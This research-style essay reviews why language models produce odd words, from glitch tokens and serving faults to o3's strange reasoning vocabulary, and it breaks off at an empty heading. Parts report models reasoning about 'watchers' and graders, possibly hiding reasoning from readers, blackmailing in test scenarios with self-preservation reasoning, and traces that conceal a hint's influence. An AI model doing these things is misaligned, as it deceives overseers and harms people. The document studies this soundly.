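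Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this explanation across many open models. They flagged the 2% of tokens whose embedding values looked least trained, then gave the model repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to appear in its output. They counted a flagged token as confirmed to be under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they also counted how often each token had occurred, and their measures of under-training closely tracked those counts.

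The mismatch between vocabulary and training data also showed up in comparisons between models. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in the two GPT-2 models. The additional tokens included "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 10. Across the models studied, such tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

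By 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI appeared to have patched the original problem in ChatGPT. Under a broader definition, glitch tokens are still common in open models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten such models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases, and found that 11.86–19.50% caused failures. This doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that had barely figured in training, whereas Tang and colleagues counted any token that a model could not repeat, spell or measure in characters. Models can fail to count the letters even in a familiar word because they read tokens rather than letters. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens that Tang and colleagues counted failed only the counting task.

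These failures sometimes produce coherent text. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but if the user leaves out the space, it describes a fort-building game. Someone who saw only the second answer might take it for a joke or an imaginative reading of the name.

Tang and colleagues propose a repair that provides the best evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures. It replaces a failing token with a sequence of shorter tokens that spell exactly the same text, without changing the model. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tasks. Since the text and the model stayed the same, the way the text had been divided into tokens must have caused those failures.

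There is much less evidence about today's leading closed models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition for GPT-6 and a forum post for Opus 5. In the post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), Claude responds with strange text to a prompt that contains only "see the below" and a dash. When someone asks why, it claims the user sent that text. Hruss at first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, then decided that Claude was filling in what looked like an unfinished message. That explanation fits better than a glitch token because the prompt contains ordinary words.

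### What to compare before interpreting

Finding causes like these takes more than one reply. An investigator can start by giving the same varied prompts to the current model and an earlier version. If a word has become much more common across unrelated subjects, training is the likely reason. Running the prompts with and without standing instructions, such as a personality setting, can show whether those instructions contribute. Lowering the temperature helps to separate improbable words picked by chance from words to which the model gives a high probability, though software faults can appear even at a temperature of zero, as they did with Claude in December 2024.

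Comparing providers is also useful, because several companies may run the same model on different equipment. Neither the stray characters nor the missing top tokens affected Claude on third-party platforms, so sending the same prompts there would have pointed to a fault in Anthropic's own service. Reruns with other providers can also help explain strange vocabulary in reasoning traces. The investigator should keep the temperature and instructions the same, since providers' defaults may differ. Even then, a fault can also affect other platforms. The misrouting fault reached Amazon's, where it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. If the oddity follows an unusual name in the prompt, respelling the name or adding a space is a quick test for a glitch token.

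Measuring how often a model uses a rare word requires a lot of text. If a word appears in one reply in ten thousand, an investigator needs about thirty thousand replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Fifty reruns can expose a strong habit but can't show that a rare word has doubled in frequency. Developers have enough traffic to make such counts, but most users don't.

Users can check incident reports. Someone who found a Thai greeting in an English answer from Opus 4.1 on 26 August 2025 can look up the model and date in Anthropic's account and find a likely explanation without running any tests. A software fault of that kind accounts for the inserted word itself, so there is no reason to look for a message in it. Learning that a word is one of the model's habits is less conclusive. A habitual word can still stand in for a plainer one, so the programmer whose model mentioned a goblin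 in the cache settings should still check the cache.

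## Do the strange words in reasoning traces do any work?

Mentions of goblins became more common in ChatGPT's answers because a reward favoured answers that contained them. Developers often train reasoning traces differently. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, and it receives a score for the answer alone, whether or not the reasoning is in good English. After long training of this kind, some traces contain words that no reader would expect. These words may help the model reach its answers, or they may just have happened to appear in traces that led to correct ones.

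### The vocabulary of o3

The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its traces use "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions", "parted", "overshadow" and "marinade" far more often than ordinary prose does, and some passages are barely readable. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to its task in readable sentences.

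Other uses are easier to follow than the string of illusions because the context suggests a plain equivalent for each strange word. o3 writes that it wants "to appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might check its work. An early version of o3 writes that "using code to compute is parted of conversation" and that someone could "inspect vantage of conversation". "Parted" appears in place of "part", and "vantage" seems to mean a view or record of the conversation.

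OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured this vocabulary in an appendix to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text and looked for extreme outliers. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in web text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its traces on tests of alignment. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000. Ratios can be this large because a word is rare in web text. If, for illustration, "marinade" appeared there once in ten million words, it would appear about once in 1,200 words in o3's traces on science questions.

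The unusual words were almost absent early in o3's reinforcement learning on general tasks and became much more common as training continued. This suggests that training caused them, rather than a sampling accident or a fault in one server.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked how the meanings of several other words changed during the same training. "Metagaming" is its term for reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised, beyond what the task mentions. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first. Later versions used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario that might be checking or grading the model. The researchers found these shifts only through extensive manual review, because an ordinary word doesn't stand out when it refers to something new. They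 contrast such words with "disclaim" and "illusions", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning.

The meaning of names can broaden in a similar way. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests its report focuses on, OpenAI found "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

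A co-author of the metagaming report has since said that the shifts in meaning were present before safety training, and that the repeated loops came almost entirely from that training. If so, the odd use of "watchers" and the strings of "illusions" arose at different stages, and showing that one is meaningful or useless tells us little about the other.

### Six explanations and their predictions

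1a3orn sets out six possible causes of strange traces, which could operate together or succeed one another during training.

| Explanation | How the words arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | Words acquire new senses that let the model work more efficiently | Removing the words hurts performance a great deal, and their frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
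| By-products, or "spandrels" | Successful attempts happened to contain the words, and training strengthened everything in those attempts | Removing the words costs little or nothing |
| Clearing the context | Filler separates the model from a line of reasoning it keeps repeating | The words come in large blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| Hiding | The model disguises its reasoning from readers | The words are more common where someone is likely to be checking |
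| Natural drift | Wording wanders because nothing holds it in place | Penalising odd wording costs no performance |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | The words appear with unusual combinations of tasks and do not become much more common during training |

The word "marinade" was more frequent in science questions than in alignment tests, which counts against hiding as the main cause. Conflicting habits alone would not explain the steady growth of o3's vocabulary. There is also some evidence against pure drift, since performance fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language in its traces. But mixing English and Chinese is not the same as using "vantage" oddly, so this result doesn't establish that stopping the odd usage would also lower performance.

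The by-product explanation has a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including a stumble that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay quotes a report from Meta that seems to describe the same process. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later when some successful attempts contained it.

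Arun Jose, a researcher whose study of strange traces appeared soon afterwards, proposed in the same discussion that the words might help the model even if they are useless as reasoning. Each token gives the network another round of computation, and training may have tied useful computation to words that don't express it. He expected the model to perform worse without them, "though not much worse". On this account, a strange word could affect the answer without having a meaning that a reader could recover.

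### Is it shorthand?

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers may penalise length, and a model might respond by packing more information into each word. If o3 did this, its strange vocabulary would be a kind of shorthand that a reader could learn to translate.

An informal experiment from 2026 tested this idea with entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable a sequence of tokens is. A model that put more information into each token should produce text with higher entropy. The researcher gave the same prompts to two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B, one trained with reinforcement learning to reason and one trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning version's traces had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token, equivalent to choosing among about 40% fewer equally likely tokens. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than its ordinary answers.

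This is modest evidence against compression. The calculation counted how often each token appeared and ignored its context. Text for users also contains varied adjectives that raise entropy without adding much information, and training might remove that variety first and begin to compress later. The researcher could not test this because no suitable series of training checkpoints was public. The experiment also did not include o3.

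DeepSeek V3.2, trained with a penalty for length, writes increasingly clipped sentences as it works through puzzles about the order of events named after animals. It also abbreviates the names, but this can use more tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, and the same passage with the names written out came to 89. The model had imitated the look of human shorthand without saving tokens. Another trace contained a Chinese phrase with a typing error, 到 for 道. The two characters have the same pronunciation, so people who type Chinese phonetically often confuse them. The most likely source of this error is also human text, in this case someone's hasty notes.

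In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers tried to produce a compressed language directly by rewarding small models for staying close to a token budget. With a budget of 10 tokens, one model shortened its responses to about 270 tokens and answered 86.5% of the problems correctly, compared with 88.8% with a budget of 500. But its reasoning was still in ordinary English. Another model, trained for longer with a budget of 50 tokens, replaced useful working with filler. In one trace, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice and got the answer wrong. The researchers found no trace that was both illegible and useful.

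The researchers obtained much stranger text by training at a temperature of 1.5. While calculating how many weeks someone would need to save for a phone, one model scattered foreign characters and programming terms between the steps. The arithmetic remained legible, and the model reached the right answer. It had apparently learned to ignore the nonsense, and it could not explain the tokens when asked. Some of the same odd tokens appeared in several independent training runs, so recurrence across runs does not guarantee that a word has a function.

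These were small models with artificial pressures. A commenter on the project suggested that longer training might eventually give the nonsense a use. 1a3orn similarly suggested that a word could begin as a by-product and become functional later.

### What the theory of drift does and doesn't prove

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the drift explanation a mathematical form. They define a model's drift as its average distance from the traces and answers that people would produce for the same prompts:

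$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *P*<sup>HL</sup> is the distribution of human text, and *π* is the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people might well write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training which rewards only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning traces can drift from human text. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of example traces does limit drift, because the model has to keep matching the examples. The proof shows that answer-only rewards allow strange wording, but not that they cause it.

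Sullivan and Koller's third theorem implies that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can achieve. This does not prove that strange words are useful, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. A model that reasoned in perfect English would still drift without limit if it became ever more certain of the right answer on questions where people sometimes err. Sullivan and Koller accept that the change can lie entirely in the answers, though they still class it as language drift.

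Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, using either example solutions or rewards based only on the final answer. Other small models then read part of each trace, without seeing the problem, and guessed the answer. Traces from reward training were harder to follow for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to learn something closer to a new skill. Sullivan and Koller conclude that strange wording is a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

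Llama and Gemma traces from answer-only training were again harder to follow than those from imitation when the readers were other training runs of the same model. Separate runs had diverged, which fits drift better than convergence on one efficient language, although each run could have found a different code. The comparison also somewhat favours imitation, because those models learned to copy solutions that people had written.

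### Jose's fourteen models

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the most direct attempt to find out whether strange text helps. Jose gave 14 models difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

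Jose split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score how hard each chunk was to read. A score of 3 might indicate condensed but understandable notes, while text scoring above 5 was difficult to follow. Every reasoning model except the Claude versions sometimes produced illegible traces, but each returned to readable English for its answer. On a chemistry problem, R1 wrote phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" before answering 2.

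DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained R1 from, almost never produced such text, so Jose attributed the change to reinforcement learning. Traces also became less legible as they went on, and harder questions produced less legible traces even after he adjusted for length.

To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose took traces from QwQ and cut each one where a chunk first scored 6 or more for illegibility. He gave the legible opening to another copy of QwQ and made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. If the illegible text had been worthless, one might have expected the legible part to be enough.

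However, the cut also removed any ordinary reasoning that came later and kept the model from finishing. Cutting equally long, fully legible traces at similar points would show how much the interruption alone lowers accuracy. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the 53% figure to the illegible words.

For his second test, Jose left the traces intact. He generated 100 traces from QwQ for each question and checked whether the more legible ones led to correct answers more often. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged close to zero (0.061). He concluded that the strange text was probably not a superior private language, because traces that used more of it should then have succeeded more often. The strange text could still help on some questions and hurt on others, or work just as well as English.

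### The same model from another provider

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models, and it sent his R1 requests to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with R1 hosted by Novita, using the same 100 questions, three traces for each question and the same GPT-4o judge.

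| Measure | Targon, Jose's run | Novita, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Highly illegible traces | 29.4% above 7 | None above 5 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nostalgebraist could not reproduce the 29.4% figure from Jose's published data and found that about 20% of traces scored 7 or above. The contrast is large with either figure. Only three of the Novita traces scored as high as 5, and the judge flagged them for awkward syntax, repetition and chemical notation.

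On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This makes it hard to argue that Novita served a weaker model that lacked R1's strange but powerful language. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies served R1 with the same reduced numerical precision. The most likely explanation is a serving fault at Targon, of the same general kind as those that put wrong tokens into ChatGPT's and Claude's answers. Nostalgebraist could not check this against DeepSeek's own service because it no longer offered R1.

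Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared the model's performance across providers before choosing one. He added that the judge had sometimes given inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

His R1 results therefore can't show how strange R1's language became through training, and the contrast with DeepSeek-V3 is much weaker evidence. The rerun did not cover QwQ, the model used in the cutting and resampling experiments. Jose thought the results of those experiments were less sensitive to the provider, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. Nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the rerun compared illegible traces with legible ones, not with having no further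 reasoning.

None of this explains the strange words in o3's reasoning traces. Nostalgebraist describes the bad R1 traces as "token soup", close to random picks from the whole vocabulary, and notes that the problem can also affect answers. But o3 keeps using the same small set of words, which became more common during training.

### Deleting and rewording

If a model gets the answer wrong after an investigator deletes every "vantage" and "illusions" from its trace, the words may have carried information it needed. But the deletion also leaves text unlike the traces the model was trained on, and the broken sentences and sudden jumps can disrupt its predictions even if the missing words held no information. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* raises this objection to deleting nonsense tokens. It proposes training one copy of a model on the original traces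 and another on traces without the nonsense, then comparing their accuracy, so that each copy continues the kind of text it was trained on.

An unchanged answer is easier to interpret because it means the model could answer that problem without the deleted words. The model may still have replaced them with something equivalent later in the trace.

Replacement keeps the sentence whole but can create the same mismatch. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictional scenarios in which reasoning models might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern, which they had either written by hand or taken from other traces. These generally had little effect on the final decision. The effects were much larger when they instead let the model generate many possible next sentences and chose one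 with the desired meaning, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail disappeared completely. An investigator who replaced "watchers" with "graders" by hand and saw no change could therefore be underestimating the idea's influence, because the model may ignore words that don't fit its own reasoning.

Paraphrasing extends the replacement test from single words to a whole trace. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a system that rewords the reasoning after every step or every few steps before the model continues. If performance doesn't fall, the model probably doesn't depend on anything a paraphrase would lose, such as a private code in its choice of words. A fall doesn't by itself show such dependence, because rewording can moderately reduce accuracy in models that weren't trained to handle it.

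The paraphrase also has to keep the meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged the reworded trace equivalent to the original in 98% of cases in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. The rewording tended to lose subtle details of long arguments. With o3's vocabulary, an investigator would have to decide what "vantage" means before even paraphrasing "inspect vantage of conversation". They could try both "view of the conversation" and "record of the conversation", but if both worked equally well, they still wouldn't know which was right, or whether the word mattered.

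Changes of language are a useful comparison because the unexpected words can be translated, but knowing what they mean doesn't show whether they help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares complete traces with and without a switch between English and Chinese at a given point, and reports that a switch can help, harm or make no difference. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) finds, across more than 80,000 traces, that accurate switching is associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. Dense switching may be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a problem rather than a cause of its mistakes.

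### Resampling from the same point

Resampling avoids much of the mismatch because the model writes its own alternatives. Macar and colleagues stop a trace just before a sentence, generate 100 continuations and keep those in which the new sentence has a different meaning. They then compare the final outcomes with those that follow the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\right]$$

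*S<sub>i</sub>* is the original sentence, *T<sub>i</sub>* is its replacement, and *A* and *A′* are the outcomes with the original and with the replacement. A large value means that replacing the sentence changes the outcomes. *Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly measures how much more likely a particular later sentence in the trace is when the earlier one is present.

When a sentence is removed from a reasoning trace, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer appears, and call the number of attempts its resilience. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as one that put the model's survival first, disappeared after roughly one to four attempts. Removing them completely made almost no difference to the decision, although they were in clear English and seemed to explain the behaviour. Sentences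 that formed a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

When the idea behind an odd word returns, its wording also matters. If "watchers" disappears from one sentence and the model soon writes about graders or hidden tests, something more than a habit of using that word is probably shaping the trace. Recognising this requires a reliable way to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Macar and colleagues use a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. This works for ordinary English but may fail on "vantage illusions parted".

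Text can also help a model without being a correct account of how it reached its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic maths problems where a program could check every step. When they scrambled tokens in the training traces at a level of 10%, the resulting model never produced a valid trace, but it was about as accurate as a model trained on clean traces, even on problems harder than any in its training. At 30%, accuracy on those harder problems fell sharply, from 83% to 44% at the first difficulty level beyond the training range.

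They trained another model on traces that belonged to different problems. Its own traces looked like mathematical working but described quantities that had nothing to do with the question. It still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, mostly because it did well on short ones. On harder problems it did little better than a program that always answered zero. The correct answers to the short problems must have come largely from computation that the traces didn't describe.

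Conversely, text can transmit an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that didn't mention it. They then moved longer and longer portions of that trace into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Because the trace never mentioned the hint, reading it more closely would not have revealed the source of its effect.

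## How can a new use of words be told from incoherence?

Researchers can test an odd word in a reasoning trace by checking how it affects the model's answer. A cryptic poem doesn't lead to an answer they can check, so readers tend to judge it by how much sense they can make of it, which is a weak test because a skilled reader can make sense of almost anything. The Xeno Sutra, an imitation Buddhist scripture that OpenAI's o3 wrote in April 2025, is a good example for studying the difference between what a text contains and what its readers add.

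### A scripture written on request

*The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) presents a text generated by ChatGPT, with a detailed commentary. Shanahan, a computer scientist, obtained the text in a conversation of 29 turns. The early turns were about theories of a conscious universe, role play by language models, and whether a sufficiently accurate imitation of consciousness could become real consciousness. He invited the model to play "the being it wants to become" and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. Then he asked it to recite the Xeno Sutra, "a barely legible thing of such linguistic invention and alien beauty" that no living human could fully grasp it. The model produced four versions, and the published one was chosen for its striking imagery and apparent depth.

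The poem has twelve short verses. In the third, emptiness speaks in four notes, "ka la ré Ōm", and the fourth verse glosses each one. Ka is a fracture that refuses to bleed, la is a mirror that remembers a face it has never seen, ré is a child's word for lightning, and Ōm is a hush that outlives its own echo. Shanahan and colleagues read the four notes as a history of the cosmos. In their reading, the fracture separates self from world, the mirror is thought turning on itself, the lightning is the Buddha's awakening, and the hush is the silence that follows. They then use this sequence to interpret the whole poem.

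They also find "accurate descriptions, in coded form" of how language models are trained and run. Verse 5 builds the mantra one syllable at a time, much as a model adds tokens to a text. They interpret the lattice that "blooms" in the pauses as the neural network at work. Verse 9 describes a library in which every book is the first half of "your autobiography". Verse 10 begins "Choose none, read all" and ends with a new author walking away. On their reading, the library is the training data, reading everything is the training run, and the author is the finished model.

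The library passage is the best evidence for this interpretation, because several lines in a row fit it in the right order. The prompts had also cast the model as an AI, so its activations may well have carried information about AI as it wrote. Shanahan and colleagues call the theme unsurprising for that reason. But the same lines could also describe a person changed by reading, and other lines fit less well. Shanahan and colleagues connect the "velvet integers" of verse 8 with the weighted connections between a network's layers, although those weights usually aren't whole numbers. In verse 3, each note contains all the others, but an early token in a model's output doesn't contain the later ones, and they interpret that line as Buddhist doctrine instead. If a line that doesn't fit one theme can always be assigned to another, no line can count against the interpretation.

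Readers also supply much of the cosmic history themselves. The same four glosses, in the order hush, lightning, fracture, mirror, would tell an equally familiar creation story, in which silence gives way to a flash, then to division and finally to self-awareness. Four glosses can be arranged in 24 orders, and a resourceful commentator could probably find a story in many of them.

Shanahan and colleagues say that meaning can be found in the text, which is a more cautious conclusion than the word "coded" suggests. They make no claim about where that meaning comes from. They also deny that the sutra is the AI's "true voice", because they think a model that can play many roles doesn't have one. Their position is compatible with the text expressing no intended content beyond the broad themes of its prompts.

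### Prompt, selection and charity

Shanahan asked the model for something barely legible, so a clear sutra would have been a worse answer to his prompt. An obscure line is therefore no sign that the model had something difficult to express.

Experiments with invented words also show how much the request matters. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) simulated the online communities where real Korean coinages had emerged, using four copies of the same model for each community. When the copies simply talked, they settled on a new name in 8–24% of sessions, depending on the model. Personas and a description of the community's way of speaking raised this to 38–84%, and a sentence listing ways to form Korean words raised it to 88–94%. That sentence didn't ask for a new word, but its wording affected how the names were formed. When it mentioned only shortening, 44% of the new names were abbreviations,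 compared with 32% under the neutral wording and 18% of the human coinages. The simulation covered only 25 words, so these percentages are rough.

Readers who see only the best of several versions will overestimate how reliably the model writes lines that seem profound. Suppose that one sutra in four happens to contain such lines. Someone who generates four and keeps the best will have a sutra with such lines 68% of the time, since the chance that all four lack them is 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or 32%.

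Originality doesn't distinguish a new use of words from incoherence either. Shanahan and colleagues searched the web for 27 of the sutra's phrases and found no hits for 21, which makes copying unlikely. But new phrases, probably including "a parliament of damp thermostats," are easy to produce by combining unrelated words.

Charitable reading means choosing the interpretation on which a text makes the most sense. Conversation depends on it, as in Davidson's account of how listeners understand Mrs Malaprop. In conversation, though, the speaker may object to a charitable guess or go on to say something that doesn't fit it, a check that is missing when a commentator interprets a finished text. A determined reader could find a Buddhist teaching in o3's "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade": every vantage is an illusion, each illusion we part is overshadowed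 by the next, and the unawakened mind marinates in them all. The teaching is coherent, but nothing suggests that o3 represented it.

Shanahan and colleagues propose that a text gains more meaning and value the deeper the commentary it elicits. That is a reasonable way to decide which texts deserve attention. But if commentary helps create the meaning, its depth can't be evidence that the meaning was there beforehand.

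### Comparisons that could go against a reading

The three rejected sutras would be a good place to start. If they also describe the training of a model, using different imagery, the theme recurs across samples and probably reflects something the model represented. If they support equally rich readings about different subjects, the richness may come mainly from the reader. If they are dull, the published version may have been unusually good by chance. Three texts are too few for a firm answer, but an investigator could generate more, including some from a conversation that hadn't already mentioned AI.

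Shuffling the verses would test the overall story. One group of commentators would read the verses in their original order and another in a random order, without being told which they had. If both groups found an equally convincing progression from division to silence, little of that progression would come from the text.

Readers who know neither the author nor the prompts could list the themes they notice. If few of them mentioned AI, it would seem more likely that the coded description came from knowing the text's source. Other readers could read the published commentary, with its quotations removed, and try to identify which of the four versions of the sutra it describes. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a much higher rate would show that the commentary captures something specific to that version.

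A pattern that passes these comparisons might still have emerged as the model wrote. As with Marion Starlight, resampling could help test this. An investigator with suitable access could restart the text after verse 3, before any gloss appears, and see whether "ka" usually came to mean some kind of break or division. Ōm would be less informative because its established religious sense would make similar glosses likely anyway.

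### Five tests for a new usage

A new word that a model uses repeatedly offers more to test than a mantra that appears in just three verses. In an invented example, a model reviews a delayed kitchen renovation and blames the delay on "noddrift", its word for cases where everyone nods along to a plan but each person has a slightly different version in mind. The table compares the results one would expect if "noddrift" has a settled use with those one would expect if o3's string about illusions is word salad.

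| Test | "Noddrift" | "Vantage illusions parted…" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it support inferences? | Readers infer that nobody objected at the time and that people now remember different plans | Readers draw no conclusions, or conflicting ones |
| Does it stay stable across contexts? | The model uses it for the same pattern in a wedding and a trade deal | Similar strings appear with no consistent connection to the subject |
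| Does it combine with other words? | "Noddrift-proof minutes" would record exactly what each person had agreed to | Adding "not" makes no difference that anyone can describe |
| Does it mark a distinction that ordinary words miss? | "Misunderstanding" leaves out the apparent agreement | Replacing "illusions" with "shadows" loses nothing identifiable |
| Can others use it correctly? | People who have seen a few examples pick out the same new cases | People agree no more often than chance |

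These tests apply to a usage, not to every string that contains it. "Vantage" does better on them than the string containing it, because o3 also used the word where the context suggested a plain equivalent. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), a study of new words in published writing and on Twitter, lists compounds and new senses of existing words as separate kinds. "Noddrift" would be a compound, whose parts help a newcomer guess its meaning. o3's "vantage" may be a new sense, and a newcomer is likely to assume the old one.

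Poetry can fail most of the tests and still be worth reading. A striking metaphor may appear only once, and it may suggest several things without implying any of them. Failing the tests therefore means only that there is no evidence of a settled usage.

*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes software with versions of these tests built in. Its agents invent names for unfamiliar things. Before an agent adds a word, it compares the thing to be named with the things its existing words stand for, and it rejects the new word if the similarity score reaches 0.9. Each accepted word starts with a confidence of zero, which changes with the outcomes of exchanges with other agents. The first rule enforces a distinction, and the second tracks whether others can use the word. Because the software imposes these standards, the agents' success doesn't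 show that models meet them when they coin words unprompted.

How an investigator asks other people or models to use a word also matters. Kim and colleagues tested 21 models on Korean neologisms. When models could not define a word, they still picked it correctly from four options to fill a gap in a sentence 85.9% of the time. After seeing one example sentence, they gave an exact definition for only 39.8% of words older than their training cutoff and 25.8% of newer ones. Multiple choice would therefore make "noddrift" look better understood than it was. Asking people to define it or apply it to new cases would be a harder test.

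A word can also look natural without having been chosen for its meaning. When Kim and colleagues gave one model the parts of real coinages, it combined them by the same method as the people who coined them in 82% of cases, but it often produced a different word. A well-formed compound like "noddrift" may show only that a model has learned how people build compounds.

### Teaching a model a word

When a model coins a word spontaneously, nobody knows in advance what, if anything, it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, avoided this problem by giving Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, new words whose intended effects they had chosen. For each of seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence, they added a token to the vocabulary and paired questions ending in "Give me a [new word] answer"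 with answers that showed the behaviour. Training changed only the new token's embedding.

They then asked the model what the word meant. It had never seen a definition, yet it described the word for wrong answers as standing for a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put them in the word's place and measured whether the behaviour followed. They call this plug-in evaluation, and score it by how far the behaviour moves from the model's normal level to the level in the training examples:

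$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{normal level}}{\text{training level}-\text{normal level}}$$

For example, the model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for a "statement" answer, using one of the model's own synonyms, the average fell to 7.0, which is 86% of the way from the model's normal length to that of the training examples.

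Across the seven behaviours, the trained words closed 92% of the gap on average, and longer descriptions closed 83%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, wrote these descriptions by turning Gemma's answers to a twelve-question survey into a single instruction. Single synonyms did much worse, with the first one Gemma offered closing 25% of the gap and the best closing 39%. So Gemma could often usefully describe a word it had learned only from examples, though less well with a single synonym.

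However, a description can reproduce a new word's effect without capturing its meaning. The training examples for the wrong-answer word contained factual errors and other fatal flaws. From Gemma's descriptions of the word, Gemini wrote an instruction to give unhelpful replies, random words and strings of characters. This instruction closed 127% of the gap because the test scored only how wrong the answers were, and a random string can be as wrong as a confident falsehood. A description can also work for the wrong reason. Another new word made the model use "like" as often as possible, and Gemma's survey answers were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini copied this habit instead of relying on anything Gemma said about the word. Even so, that description closed only 32% of the gap.

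They also tested whether the words could be combined. Words trained in a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, but only 52% in prompts that combined two of the words. Training on varied patterns raised the 52% to 76%. A word can therefore work well in a familiar sentence without being as flexible as an ordinary adjective.

### "Lack" and "poornessily"

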